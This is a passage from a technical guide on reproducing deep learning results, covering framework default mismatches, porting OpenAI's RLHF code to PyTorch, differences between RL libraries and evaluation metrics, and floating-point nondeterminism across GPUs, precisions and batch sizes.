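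Even the same code with the same weights gives somewhat different outputs on different processors. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (Li, 2025) compared 19 vision models on a CPU with the same models on a GPU and in compiled form, and 72.0% of 672 checks passed. In the results table, loosening the absolute tolerance from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$ raised the pass rate only from 71.4% to 73.8%, so rounding cannot explain most of the failures. Li attributes most of them to the tightest tolerance, which the table does not support.

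Object detectors propose many overlapping boxes, sort them by score and discard the duplicates. A tiny change in two nearly equal scores can reverse their order and change which box is kept. In an example from Li's analysis, breaking ties by the boxes' coordinates restored agreement. A port check for these models should compare the scores and boxes before sorting.

### Defaults that differ without an error

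Layers with the same name can have different settings in different frameworks. Checking the port layer by layer with copied weights reveals many of these differences, but not differences in how the weights are initialized, because copying overwrites the initial weights.

| Setting | TensorFlow and Keras | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of dense and convolutional layers | Glorot uniform: variance $2/(n_\text{in}+n_\text{out})$ | Uniform between $\pm 1/\sqrt{n_\text{in}}$: variance $1/(3n_\text{in})$ |
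| Starting biases | Zero | Random, same range as the weights |
| Batch-normalization momentum | 0.99 (share of the old average kept) | 0.1 (share of the new batch added) |
| Batch-normalization epsilon | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Padding of a 3×3 filter at stride 2, even image size | `same` adds one row and column, at the bottom and right | `padding=1` adds one on every side |
| Bilinear resizing | TensorFlow 1 aligns the pixels' corners, TensorFlow 2 their centers | Aligns the centers |
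| Adam's epsilon | $10^{-7}$ in Keras, $10^{-8}$ in TensorFlow 1 | $10^{-8}$, in a different formula |

*Weight initialization.* $n_\text{in}$ and $n_\text{out}$ are the numbers of inputs and outputs of a neuron. For a 3×3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels, both are 576, so the standard deviation of the starting weights is by default 0.042 in Keras and 0.024 in PyTorch. Image classifiers with batch normalization often tolerate this difference. Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to it, because the starting weights determine the first actions and so the first data the program learns from.

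Rao, Aljalbout and colleagues (2020), in *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice*, found that two OpenAI codebases initialize network weights differently. Baselines uses orthogonal initialization, and Spinning Up uses TensorFlow's default, Xavier. They then trained several algorithms on six simulated control tasks with ten seeds each. The TD3 algorithm learned fastest and finished best with orthogonal initialization. With another common scheme, some runs on a pole-balancing task never learned anything.

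Batch normalization subtracts the batch average from each channel, divides by the square root of the sum of the variance and a small constant, epsilon, and keeps running averages for use at test time. Keras's momentum of 0.99 corresponds to 0.01 in PyTorch. A replicator who copies 0.99 unchanged gets averages that come almost entirely from the latest batch, and test accuracy then fluctuates from epoch to epoch. The default epsilon is 0.001 in Keras and 0.00001 in PyTorch, which matters when a channel varies little. If the variance is 0.001, Keras divides by 0.045 and PyTorch by 0.032, so the outputs differ by a factor of 1.4.

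For a 3×3 filter at stride 2 on an image 224 pixels wide, TensorFlow's and PyTorch's padding rules both give an output 112 wide, so a shape check won't catch the difference between them. But TensorFlow places the filters one pixel further right and down. If the network halves the image this way five times, the shifts add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 pixels of the original image. A network trained from scratch can adapt to either rule, but converted weights will give worse results. In PyTorch, padding the input by hand on the right and bottom and then setting `padding=0` reproduces TensorFlow's behavior.

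*Resizing.* When TensorFlow 1 halves an image's width and height with its default settings, it keeps every second pixel. TensorFlow 2 averages neighboring pixels because it measures positions from pixel centers, and PyTorch's `interpolate` does the same. For larger reductions, none of these functions uses every pixel by default. At a quarter of the width and height, TensorFlow 2 and PyTorch use 4 of every 16. The Python image library Pillow blurs the image first so that every pixel affects the result. PyTorch's torchvision library began doing this by default for tensor images in version 0.17, so the same resizing code can give different pixels after an upgrade.

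The dropout argument also differs between frameworks. In TensorFlow 1 it is the probability of keeping a neuron, and in PyTorch it is the probability of dropping one. A value of 0.9 copied from TensorFlow 1 to PyTorch therefore drops 90% of the neurons on average during training.

### Adam's epsilon

Adam, probably the most common optimizer, shows how two correct implementations can train differently with the same settings. It keeps a running average $m_t$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $v_t$ of the squared gradient, and divides one by the square root of the other. The small constant epsilon prevents division by zero. The factors $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ correct for the fact that both averages start at zero. PyTorch computes

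$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)}{\sqrt{v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)}+\varepsilon}$$

while TensorFlow computes

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}\cdot\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\hat\varepsilon}$$

Both versions appear in the original Adam paper. Multiplying the top and bottom of PyTorch's fraction by $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$ turns it into TensorFlow's, except that the constant becomes $\varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$. The two agree only if

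$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$$

With Adam's usual $\beta_2 = 0.999$, PyTorch's epsilon at step 1 is equivalent to a TensorFlow epsilon about 0.03 times as large, because $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t} = \sqrt{0.001} \approx 0.032$. This factor rises to 0.31 by step 100 and 0.80 by step 1,000, so no single value of epsilon makes the two match throughout training.

The effect on the first step is easy to work out. At step 1, $m_1 = (1-\beta_1)g$ and $v_1 = (1-\beta_2)g^2$, where $g$ is the gradient. PyTorch then moves the weight by $\eta|g|/(|g|+\varepsilon)$ and TensorFlow by $\eta|g|/(|g|+31.6\,\hat\varepsilon)$. With epsilon set to $10^{-5}$ in both:

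| Size of the gradient | PyTorch's first step | TensorFlow's first step |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | $0.999\,\eta$ | $0.969\,\eta$ |
| $10^{-3}$ | $0.990\,\eta$ | $0.760\,\eta$ |
| $10^{-4}$ | $0.909\,\eta$ | $0.240\,\eta$ |
| $10^{-5}$ | $0.500\,\eta$ | $0.031\,\eta$ |

PyTorch's Adam takes much larger early steps than TensorFlow's for weights with small gradients. With the default epsilon of $10^{-8}$, the difference is negligible unless gradients are below about a millionth. Many reinforcement learning programs use $10^{-5}$, which is large enough to matter. A port to PyTorch can reproduce TensorFlow's behavior with a short custom optimizer, or by setting PyTorch's epsilon to $\hat\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$ before each step, where $\hat\varepsilon$ is TensorFlow's epsilon and $t$ is the step number.

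### Porting OpenAI's code for learning from human preferences

In 2019, OpenAI released code for training a language model from human preferences, the technique it later used for ChatGPT. People first choose the best of several texts the model has written. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its texts get a higher predicted reward. A penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, keeps the language model close to the original.

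OpenAI wrote the code in TensorFlow 1. Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra ported it to PyTorch and described the work in Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023).

The team first got the original program to run. It needed eight V100 GPUs with 32 GB of memory each, which only Amazon's cloud service offered, at $31.21 an hour. With 16 GB per card it ran out of memory, and TensorFlow 1 would not run on newer A100 cards. Part of OpenAI's training data was corrupted or lost, so the team substituted similar public datasets. They could still compare the original with the port by running both on the same new data.

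Several differences came from the defaults of PyTorch and of Transformers, Hugging Face's library of language models:

| Detail | OpenAI's code | Default in the new libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Padding short texts | A special token outside the vocabulary, which the model skips when numbering positions | GPT-2 has no padding token |
| Length of the generated text | Always 24 tokens (words or parts of words) | Stops when the model produces an end-of-text token |
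| Variance used to rescale rewards | Divides by $n$ | Divides by $n-1$ |
| Adam | TensorFlow's formula | PyTorch's formula |

To check the padding, the team gave both versions the same padded text. After they moved the padding to the left and supplied the position numbers by hand, the printed logits for the real words agreed to three decimal places. Their first attempt to change the stopping rule, by passing the setting in the obvious way, had no effect because the model's stored configuration overrode it. In their variance test, nine rewards from 1.2 to 2.0 gave 0.0667 in TensorFlow and 0.0750 in PyTorch. The gap shrinks as the batch grows, and one argument to PyTorch's function removes it.

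Other details were in the code but easy to miss. The model samples words at a chosen temperature, a number that sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and OpenAI's code applies the same temperature when it later recomputes those probabilities. When the team left this out in an informal test, the model drifted from the original faster and performed worse. The code also initializes the last layer of the reward model with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the width of the network. OpenAI's 2020 follow-up paper omitted the square root, which would make the weights about 28 times too small in the smallest GPT-2 model, where $d$ is 768. Karpathy had to guess whether a square root was missing from the 1989 paper too.

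Adam was the hardest difference to see. To isolate it, the team recorded the prompts, generated texts and rewards from a run of OpenAI's program. They fed these to the port and compared statistics after the first two epochs of training:

| Statistic | OpenAI's original | Port with PyTorch's Adam | Port with TensorFlow-style Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence from the starting model | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
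| Share of updates that PPO clips for being too large | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest rise in a token's probability | 1.23 times | 1.81 times | 1.25 times |
| Largest fall in a token's probability | to 0.74 times | to 0.40 times | to 0.73 times |

The texts and rewards were identical, so randomness in sampling could not explain the gap. The model moved about six times as far from its starting point with PyTorch's Adam, and changing the optimizer's formula removed nearly all of the difference.

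In full training runs, the two optimizers gave similar results with the smallest GPT-2. With GPT-2 XL, which has about twelve times as many parameters, PyTorch's Adam caused large spikes in the KL divergence, up to 17.5 in one seed. Someone who checked the port only on the small model would have missed the problem.

The team's main evidence that the port matched the original program was its learning curves. On two tasks, writing text with positive sentiment and writing vividly descriptive text, the port's reward curves nearly coincided with the original's. The team judged this by eye and set no margin in advance, but the close agreement in the table makes a match by chance unlikely.

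They did not try to reproduce the 2019 paper's summarization tasks because a run took almost four days and cost about $3,000 at Amazon's price, and because training was unstable. The reward rose while the text degenerated into repeated sentences. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) later reported reproducing OpenAI's 2020 summarization work with a different family of models on Hugging Face's cluster of H100 GPUs.

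### Reinforcement learning libraries that should agree

Many researchers avoid porting by using a library's version of an algorithm instead of the original code. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, found 23 papers that assumed different implementations of an algorithm were equivalent. They tested this assumption by training five implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games, with the same hyperparameters and five seeds per game. The study took about 10,000 GPU-hours.

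OpenAI's original Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL beat a professional human player in half of their runs. The other two implementations, RLlib and Tianshou, did so in less than 15%. Tianshou's developers traced their result to a misleading code example in their repository. RLlib's developers had not responded about PPO when the paper came out.

The three good implementations performed equally well on average but differed significantly in nine games. Some of those nine differences are probably due to chance, because a 5% threshold applied to 56 games should flag about three even if the implementations did not differ. Four of the nine would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

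To find the causes, the researchers removed one difference in the code at a time and trained again. The libraries limit the size of gradients with different functions, but switching off the limit everywhere left the gaps unchanged. So did switching off Baselines' averaging of gradients over several processes.

The maximum length of an episode, a single play of the game, affected the scores. Baselines used an old simulator library, Gym, which allowed more than 108,000 frames per episode. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL used its successor, Gymnasium, which stops episodes at 108,000 frames. In the game Atlantis, Baselines had averaged 2,088,141, against 881,192 for Stable Baselines3 and 946,388 for CleanRL. With the 108,000-frame limit, the Baselines average fell to 848,218. The same change removed the significant differences in Double Dunk and Tennis.

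Scores still differed in six games, most clearly in Chopper Command, where Baselines scored 841 and the others more than 5,500. Developers of the other two libraries later noted that the programs handle time limits and clip value estimates differently, which might explain the remaining gaps.

Hundal and colleagues also repeated part of a 2017 study that recommended hyperparameters for another algorithm, DDPG, on a simulated running robot. Two of the study's three conclusions changed with the Stable Baselines3 version of DDPG. The study had found that a network with layers of 400 and 300 neurons was clearly best, but one with layers of 100 and 100 now did equally well. Leaving the rewards unscaled no longer beat the alternatives. A batch size of 128 was still the best of the three tested. Hundal and colleagues compared their runs with the study's published results instead of rerunning its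 code, so chance or a newer simulator may have contributed to the changes.

The safest choice for a replicator is the implementation the paper used, at the same version. If that no longer runs, a replicator who switches to a library's implementation should first check that it reproduces a baseline score from the paper. As with updated code, retuning should wait until the port has passed the checks.

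### When the task or the metric has changed

A port can match the original in every layer and still get a different score because the evaluation has changed. With Atari, for example, the algorithm stayed the same, but a newer library changed the episode limit.

Scores from different versions of a simulated task are not comparable. Gym and Gymnasium put the version number in each task's name. An episode of the pole-balancing task CartPole-v0 ends after 200 steps and one of CartPole-v1 after 500, so the maximum scores are 200 and 500. Robot tasks also depend on the version of MuJoCo, the underlying physics simulator. In older versions of the four-legged Ant task, the program receives 111 numbers at each step, 84 of which describe contact forces. With version 2.0 or later of the Python interface to MuJoCo, all 84 could be zero without an error message. Version 5 of these tasks in Gymnasium also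 fixed a bug that gave some robots a bonus for staying upright even on steps when they had fallen. If the original version cannot run, the replicator should train both the paper's method and its baseline in the new version and check whether they rank in the same order.

*Image quality.* The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how closely generated images resemble real ones. The program passes both sets through Inception, an image classifier, and compares the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the features it extracts:

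$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better. The Inception classifier takes images 299 pixels wide, so the program has to resize most images first. Gaurav Parmar, Richard Zhang and Jun-Yan Zhu showed in 2022 that the choice of resizing function can change the score considerably, because many common functions skip pixels when they shrink an image. JPEG compression also changes the score. PyTorch's torchvision has its own Inception weights, which differ from the TensorFlow weights used for the published scores, so a port of FID has to load the converted TensorFlow weights.

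*Translation quality.* BLEU scores a machine translation by how many of its sequences of one to four words also occur in a human reference translation. The score depends on tokenization, the rule that splits text into words. Suppose the machine writes "state-of-the-art" and the reference has "state of the art". If the program splits only at spaces, nothing matches. If it also splits at hyphens, four of the seven pieces match. In 2018 Matt Post found differences of up to 1.8 points between common BLEU configurations, mostly because research groups processed the reference text differently. That is as large as many published improvements. Post's program sacreBLEU fixes the tokenization and prints a line recording the settings, but older papers often report scores without them.

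The best check for all such metrics is to run the new evaluation code on the original outputs, such as translations or generated images, if the authors released them. This involves no training, so any difference from the published score comes from the metric or a mistake in the release. Released weights are the next best option. If neither is available, the replicator can score the new outputs under each plausible metric configuration and report the range, which shows how much of the gap the metric alone could explain.

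## How hardware and floating-point arithmetic change results

A port can pass every check and still end with different weights from the original, even with the same seed and data. Computers round almost every floating-point calculation, and the rounding depends on the GPU, the libraries and sometimes the order in which parts of the chip finish. Usually this only adds about as much noise as changing the seed. Occasionally it shifts the average score, and then running more seeds won't reproduce the published number.

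### Why the order of addition matters

A 32-bit floating-point number has room for 24 significant binary digits. Every whole number up to $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, fits exactly. The next one, 16,777,217, does not, and the computer rounds it to 16,777,216. The same three numbers therefore have two different sums:

$$(16{,}777{,}216 + 1) + 1 = 16{,}777{,}216$$

$$16{,}777{,}216 + (1 + 1) = 16{,}777{,}218$$

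In the first line, each 1 is lost to rounding when it is added. In the second, the two 1s are added together first, and adding their sum to the large number gives 16,777,218, which the number format can represent exactly.

Every matrix multiplication consists of floating-point sums, and adding the same numbers in a different order usually changes a total only slightly. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, added up lists of random numbers in 64-bit arithmetic, shuffled each list and added it up again. With a million numbers, the two totals differed by two or three parts in $10^{15}$. Most older research code uses 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds about 500 million times more coarsely, so the same shuffle could change a total around its sixth digit.

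### What changes the order

A GPU splits a long sum over thousands of threads. In the simplest scheme, each thread adds its share to a common total as soon as it is ready, so the order of the additions depends on timing, and a different order can round to a different total. This also happens on CPUs, which run fewer threads. Shanmugavelu's team ran one parallel sum ten times on a CPU and got five different totals, while a version with a fixed order gave the same total every time.

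Results also depend on which of several algorithms cuDNN uses for a convolution. With an option called benchmarking, cuDNN times the algorithms for each new input size and keeps the fastest. Small timing fluctuations can change which one it picks from one run to the next on the same machine, according to PyTorch's guide *Reproducibility*. Many old training scripts turn this option on for speed.

Kernels also divide their work according to the size of the input, so changing the batch size or the number of GPUs changes the partial sums. A CPU with AVX2 instructions handles eight 32-bit numbers at a time and one with AVX-512 handles sixteen, so a long sum typically breaks into eight partial sums on the first and sixteen on the second.

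Chips can give different results even when they do operations in the same order. Many chips can compute $a \times b + c$ in one fused step, which rounds once, or as a multiplication followed by an addition, which rounds twice. With three-digit decimal arithmetic, $1.01 \times 1.01 - 1.02$ is 0.0001 in one step but 0 in two, because the product, 1.0201, is first rounded to 1.02. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that compilers choose differently for different hardware. They also point out that Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), another cause is that Tensor Cores, the parts of an NVIDIA GPU that multiply matrices, hold their intermediate sums in internal formats that the general standard for floating-point arithmetic doesn't prescribe.

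### How one changed bit becomes a different network

A difference in the seventh digit matters because it can grow during training. Summers and Dinneen trained their 14-layer network deterministically to 90.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, then trained it again after changing one starting weight by a single bit, or about $5 \times 10^{-10}$.

| Point in training | Gap in accuracy between the two networks |
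|---|---|
| End of epoch 1 | 0.18 points |
| End of epoch 2 | 2.33 points |
| End of epoch 3 | 10.42 points |
| End of training (epoch 500) | 0.12 points |

Each gradient depends on the current weights, so a small difference in the weights changes the next gradient, which changes the weights again. A linear model doesn't amplify the difference. When Summers and Dinneen trained linear models with single-bit changes to the weights, no prediction on the test set changed. Adding one hidden layer was enough to make results vary between runs.

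The networks' accuracies converge again by the end of training, but their predictions still differ. Pairs of networks that differed by one bit at the start disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, almost exactly as often as pairs with different seeds. On ImageNet, an 18-layer network had an accuracy spread of only 0.09 points after single-bit changes, but pairs disagreed on 20.6% of the images. Individual predictions are therefore much harder to reproduce than accuracy.

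When the two researchers kept runs identical for the first 50 epochs and then let them differ, the final spread was nearly as large as when the runs differed from the start. A replicator who starts from a paper's early checkpoint should therefore expect almost the usual variance.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) repeated the comparison of sources with 4,000 runs per setting and got the same result for full-length training. With a single epoch, though, varying one source of randomness gave 25% to 40% less variance than varying all three (starting weights, image order and random changes to the images). So anyone who measures the spread on a shortened version of an experiment should vary every source of randomness.

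### The same machine, run twice

Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained a 50-layer image network 100 times on CIFAR-10, using rented NVIDIA M60 cards. Fifty runs shared one set of seeds, and the other fifty each had their own. The researchers confirmed that the shared seeds produced the same starting weights and the same order of images, so only the GPU's arithmetic differed among those fifty runs. With shared seeds, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 74% of its value with different seeds, and that of test loss was 87%.

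Morin and Willetts's data don't support their conclusion that the GPU dominates the other sources of randomness, because standard deviations don't add up like shares of a whole. Summers and Dinneen found that any one source produces most of the spread by itself. Morin and Willetts's table also gives a spread of 2.0 points for accuracy, about nine times what Summers and Dinneen measured, and only 0.003 for loss. The two columns are probably swapped, which would leave the ratios usable.

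Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained a small graph neural network 1,000 times, for ten epochs each time, to sort 2,708 scientific papers into seven subjects using the citations between them. The only source of nondeterminism was `index_add`, a PyTorch function that adds values into chosen positions of an array. All 1,000 networks ended with different weights, but they reached a similar loss, and their outputs differed from a deterministic reference by only four or five parts per million on average. Ten epochs with a small network may be too few for the differences to grow much.

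Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to hardware and floating-point differences, as it is to the starting weights. In *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) built a fully deterministic version of deep Q-learning, a method that learns to play Atari games from the screen. Besides PyTorch's deterministic mode, it needed separate seeded generators for the random moves, the sampling of past experience and the random pauses at the start of each game. Repeated runs then gave identical weights, though they couldn't achieve this in TensorFlow. They next allowed one source of randomness at a time, including nondeterministic GPU arithmetic, and trained five networks on the game Breakout for each. Individual sources changed performance substantially, though five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

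### A different processor

Nagarajan's team ran the same deterministic program on two machines and got two different learning curves. A deterministic program gives the same results each time it runs on one setup, but its results may change on a new GPU.

The widest test is still the one by Coakley and colleagues, who did 780 runs on four Intel CPUs, six AMD CPUs and three NVIDIA GPUs. They used containers with TensorFlow 2.8 or 2.9, built by either the TensorFlow team or NVIDIA.

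| Program | Task | Range of accuracy over all environments |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Recognize handwritten digits | Small, all runs above 99% |
| Two-layer recurrent network (LSTM) | Judge whether film reviews are positive | Above 8% on GPUs with the TensorFlow team's containers |
| Dense network | Spot credit card fraud | Above 6% |

The range for the film reviews came from the cuDNN bug, which made this type of network return different outputs on each run, even with deterministic settings. After the team rebuilt one of the containers with CUDA 11.3 and cuDNN 8.2.1, all three programs gave repeatable results. The largest effect in the study therefore came from a library bug that would have appeared even when running a program twice on the same machine.

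The 6% range for fraud detection is harder to interpret. Repeating a deterministic program five times gives the same result each time, so each program produced at most 52 distinct results, one per combination of processor and container. The range of 52 random draws is typically about 4.5 standard deviations, so a 6-point range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. That is large, but changing the seed on one machine might produce the same spread, and the study didn't test this. Fraud is also very rare in this dataset, and accuracy can vary widely when a program gives a rare class extra weight. The experiment is strong evidence that results change between environments, but it only weakly supports the claim that some environments are better than others.

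CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs each have their own random-number generator, as Donaghy and colleagues explain, so the same seed gives a different sequence on each. A replicator who wants the same starting weights on two machines can save them to a file and load it on both.

### A different precision

A replicator is most likely to overlook a change in number format. NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs introduced TensorFloat-32 (TF32), a mode that speeds up 32-bit matrix multiplications by reading only part of each input number. According to *Precision and Accelerating*, a guide for the medical imaging library MONAI, TF32 has the same range as an ordinary 32-bit number but stores only 10 binary digits after the leading 1.

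| Format | Significant binary digits | Next number after 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit (fp32) | 24 | 1.00000012 |
| TF32 | 11 | 1.00098 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 1.0078 |

On an Ampere card, a 1×1 matrix holding 1 times a 1×1 matrix holding 1.0001 gave exactly 1, because TF32 can't represent 1.0001. The example comes from *PyTorch and TensorFloat32*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum. Older cards have no such mode. PyTorch's defaults for 32-bit data on Ampere and later cards have changed once:

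| PyTorch version | Matrix multiplications | Convolutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 to 1.11 | TF32 | TF32 |
| 1.12 and later | Full precision | TF32 |

PyTorch (2022) announced the change with version 1.12 in June 2022. Users had repeatedly reported that their results changed with the GPU. One user's results on an RTX 3090 were "totally different" from those on a GTX 1080, a CPU and NumPy, which all agreed. Physics and chemistry models had problems because they rely on constants with exact mathematical properties. NVIDIA's code for the image generator StyleGAN2-ADA turned TF32 off. The forum post also links to someone who asked whether a change of GPU could raise a test score from 88 to 96, but this is an anecdote without a controlled comparison.

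Most networks don't need the extra precision. NVIDIA had shown that a variety of networks train as well with TF32, and PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* still recommends it for matrix multiplications when a network doesn't need full precision. TF32 stayed on by default for convolutions because almost none of the complaints were about them.

For a replicator, this means that a convolutional network from a V100 silently switches to TF32 on an A100. In the V100 project described earlier, the first run on the A100 would therefore change the hardware and the precision together. Two lines keep them apart:

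- `torch.backends.cuda.matmul.allow_tf32 = False`
- `torch.backends.cudnn.allow_tf32 = False`

If the original ran on an Ampere card with PyTorch 1.7 to 1.11, both should be `True`, unless the authors' code changed them.

Lower precision can also change results by rounding away small weight updates. In bfloat16, adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1, whatever the seed, which is why most 16-bit training keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights. Donaghy's team measured a larger change when they trained the same language model in 8-bit integers with their own library and in bfloat16 with PyTorch, on the same data in the same order. After 400 billion tokens, the losses differed by about 0.2, which is a difference of about 22% in perplexity (a standard measure of a language model's uncertainty). The team ran each setup only once and changed the library along with the number format, but a gap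 this large is unlikely to be chance.

### Settings that force determinism

PyTorch can remove most nondeterminism on a single machine. The main settings are:

| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `torch.manual_seed`, `numpy.random.seed`, `random.seed` | Fix the random numbers of three separate libraries |
| `worker_init_fn` and `generator` in the data loader | Fix random cropping and shuffling when several processes load data |
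| `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False` | Stops cuDNN from picking a convolution algorithm by timing |
| `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` | Uses deterministic algorithms where they exist and otherwise stops with an error |
| `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8` | Makes NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication library repeatable |

The last one is an environment variable that older PyTorch documentation lists as required with CUDA 10.2 or later. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* describes a toolkit that applies this setting and the two above it when the user turns on one option. PyTorch did not add `use_deterministic_algorithms` until version 1.8, so code from 2019 has fewer options. The older switch, `torch.backends.cudnn.deterministic`, covers only convolutions.

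PyTorch chooses at run time among several kernels for attention, the central operation of language models, and the faster kernels compute gradients nondeterministically. People call `use_deterministic_algorithms` with `warn_only=True` to avoid errors, but this only prints a warning and leaves those kernels nondeterministic. Training on several GPUs adds another source of variation, the order in which the GPUs combine their results. The *Reproducibility* page for vime, a reinforcement learning tool, also includes instructions for fixing this order and uninstalling a fast attention library.

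PyTorch's documentation on determinism isn't fully reliable. Shanmugavelu and colleagues got an error when they requested a deterministic version of a function that, according to the documentation, had one. Of the operations that PyTorch listed as nondeterministic, only a handful varied in 10,000 runs on an H100. PyTorch's guide, last updated in May 2026, still uses `index_add_` as its example of an operation that raises an error, although Shanmugavelu's team timed a deterministic version in 2024. Running the first hundred training steps twice and comparing the weights bit by bit is a better check than reading the list.

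The cost depends on which operations a network uses:

| What the researchers measured | Cost of determinism |
|---|---|
| cuDNN convolutions (Summers and Dinneen) | About 15% slower |
| A sum of 4 million numbers on a V100 (Shanmugavelu and colleagues) | 0.2% slower |
| The same sum on a GH200, a newer NVIDIA chip | 8% slower |
| Training the small graph network | 0.48 seconds instead of 0.18 |
| `index_add` alone on an H100 | 161 microseconds instead of 13 |

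Donglin Zhuang, Sara Hooker and colleagues found an even wider range in 2021, with slowdowns of up to 746% on one type of GPU and up to 196% on another. The slowdown is usually tolerable for an image network on a modern card, but it may not be for a graph network.

None of these determinism settings makes results carry over to another PyTorch release, another type of GPU or a CPU, as PyTorch's guide states at the top. They also can't correct a faulty library, as the cuDNN bug showed. A deterministic run is only one draw from the distribution of possible runs, so rerunning it gives the same score and no information about the spread.

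Determinism is most useful for debugging over a few steps. If two versions of the code should behave identically, comparing their weights after each step shows when they first diverge. Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiment shows that a difference in final accuracy can't be attributed to an edit just because both versions were trained with the same seed. Final scores therefore need several seeds per version, even when training is deterministic.

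### Language models and batch size

Results can also vary when a replicator only evaluates a language model, without training it. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable next token, so it should give the same answer every time, but it often doesn't. In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, showed that the main cause is the varying number of other users' requests that the server processes in the same batch (Willison, 2025). The usual explanation, that GPU threads finish in varying order, is mostly wrong, because the kernels that generate text usually contain no additions that depend on timing. The team sampled 1,000 answers to one prompt at temperature 0 and got 80 different ones, all identical for the first 102 tokens.

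LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size determines how a kernel splits its sums, and the split determines the rounding. He's team replaced the affected kernels with versions that split the sums the same way for every batch, and LMSYS built this into SGLang, a program for serving language models. In a comparison in *CertiSum* by Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), these kernels took 1.6 to 2.1 times as long. Someone who evaluates a model on their own GPU can get most of the benefit by keeping the batch size and the order of the prompts fixed.

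Different GPUs also give slightly different token probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared NVIDIA's A100, A6000 and H200 and Huawei's Ascend 910, at several batch sizes. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. The formula for turning logits into probabilities explains the pattern. If rounding changes one token's logit by a small amount $\epsilon$, its probability $p$ changes by about

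$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\epsilon$$

which is $0.25\,\epsilon$ at $p = 0.5$ and only $0.01\,\epsilon$ at $p = 0.99$. Different models varied by similar amounts, so a difference between two models' benchmark scores is more likely to come from the models themselves than from one of them being noisier.

In reinforcement learning, one program generates the text and another computes the gradients, often with different kernels. The trainer then works with slightly wrong probabilities for the text it learns from. The vLLM project (2025), which develops another serving program, made the two programs' results match bit for bit while training a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and reported more stable training than with mismatched kernels. Anyone replicating such a paper should record the version of the serving program as carefully as that of PyTorch.

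### Identical training on different chips

Until recently, nobody could check a large training run bit for bit on other hardware. One way researchers have done it is to fix the order of every addition. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a library that does this for common operations on all supported hardware, and Donaghy's team at Gensyn used it to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. RepOps also forbids fused multiply-add, sets the smallest numbers to zero on all hardware, and computes each random number directly from the seed and its position. The order of the training data does not depend on the number of GPUs. As a result, a person with a single consumer GPU, a CPU or an Apple computer can replay any step of a run that took 48 H100s about a month, and check that the result matches exactly.

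The 8-bit training ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than ordinary PyTorch in bfloat16. Partly for that reason, the model was trained on about a tenth as much data as a comparable open model.

Rhyner and colleagues instead avoid rounding altogether. Their method, CertiSum, works on a 4-bit format in which each number is one of a few small values times a shared power of two. Products of such numbers are whole multiples of a tiny unit. If their absolute values add up to less than $2^{24}$ of those units, every partial sum fits in a 32-bit floating-point number, so nothing is rounded and the order of addition doesn't matter. In their test data, 99.2% of matrix-multiplication outputs fit within 24 binary digits. CertiSum checks for this with little computation and computes the remaining outputs exactly.

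With reproducible 4-bit arithmetic, 200 training steps of a model with 8 billion parameters gave identical results on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200. Training steps took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than with ordinary 4-bit arithmetic for larger inputs, and up to 77.3% longer for smaller ones. Reproducible arithmetic is also needed more at 4 bits, because splitting the ordinary 4-bit model over four GPUs instead of two changed 18 times as many predicted tokens as the same split in bfloat16.

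These methods help only if the original team used them, so they can't recover a result from 2019. *Hawkeye* might eventually help with older hardware, because it reproduces a given GPU's Tensor Core results bit for bit on a CPU. So far it covers only matrix multiplication, which is one part of a training run.

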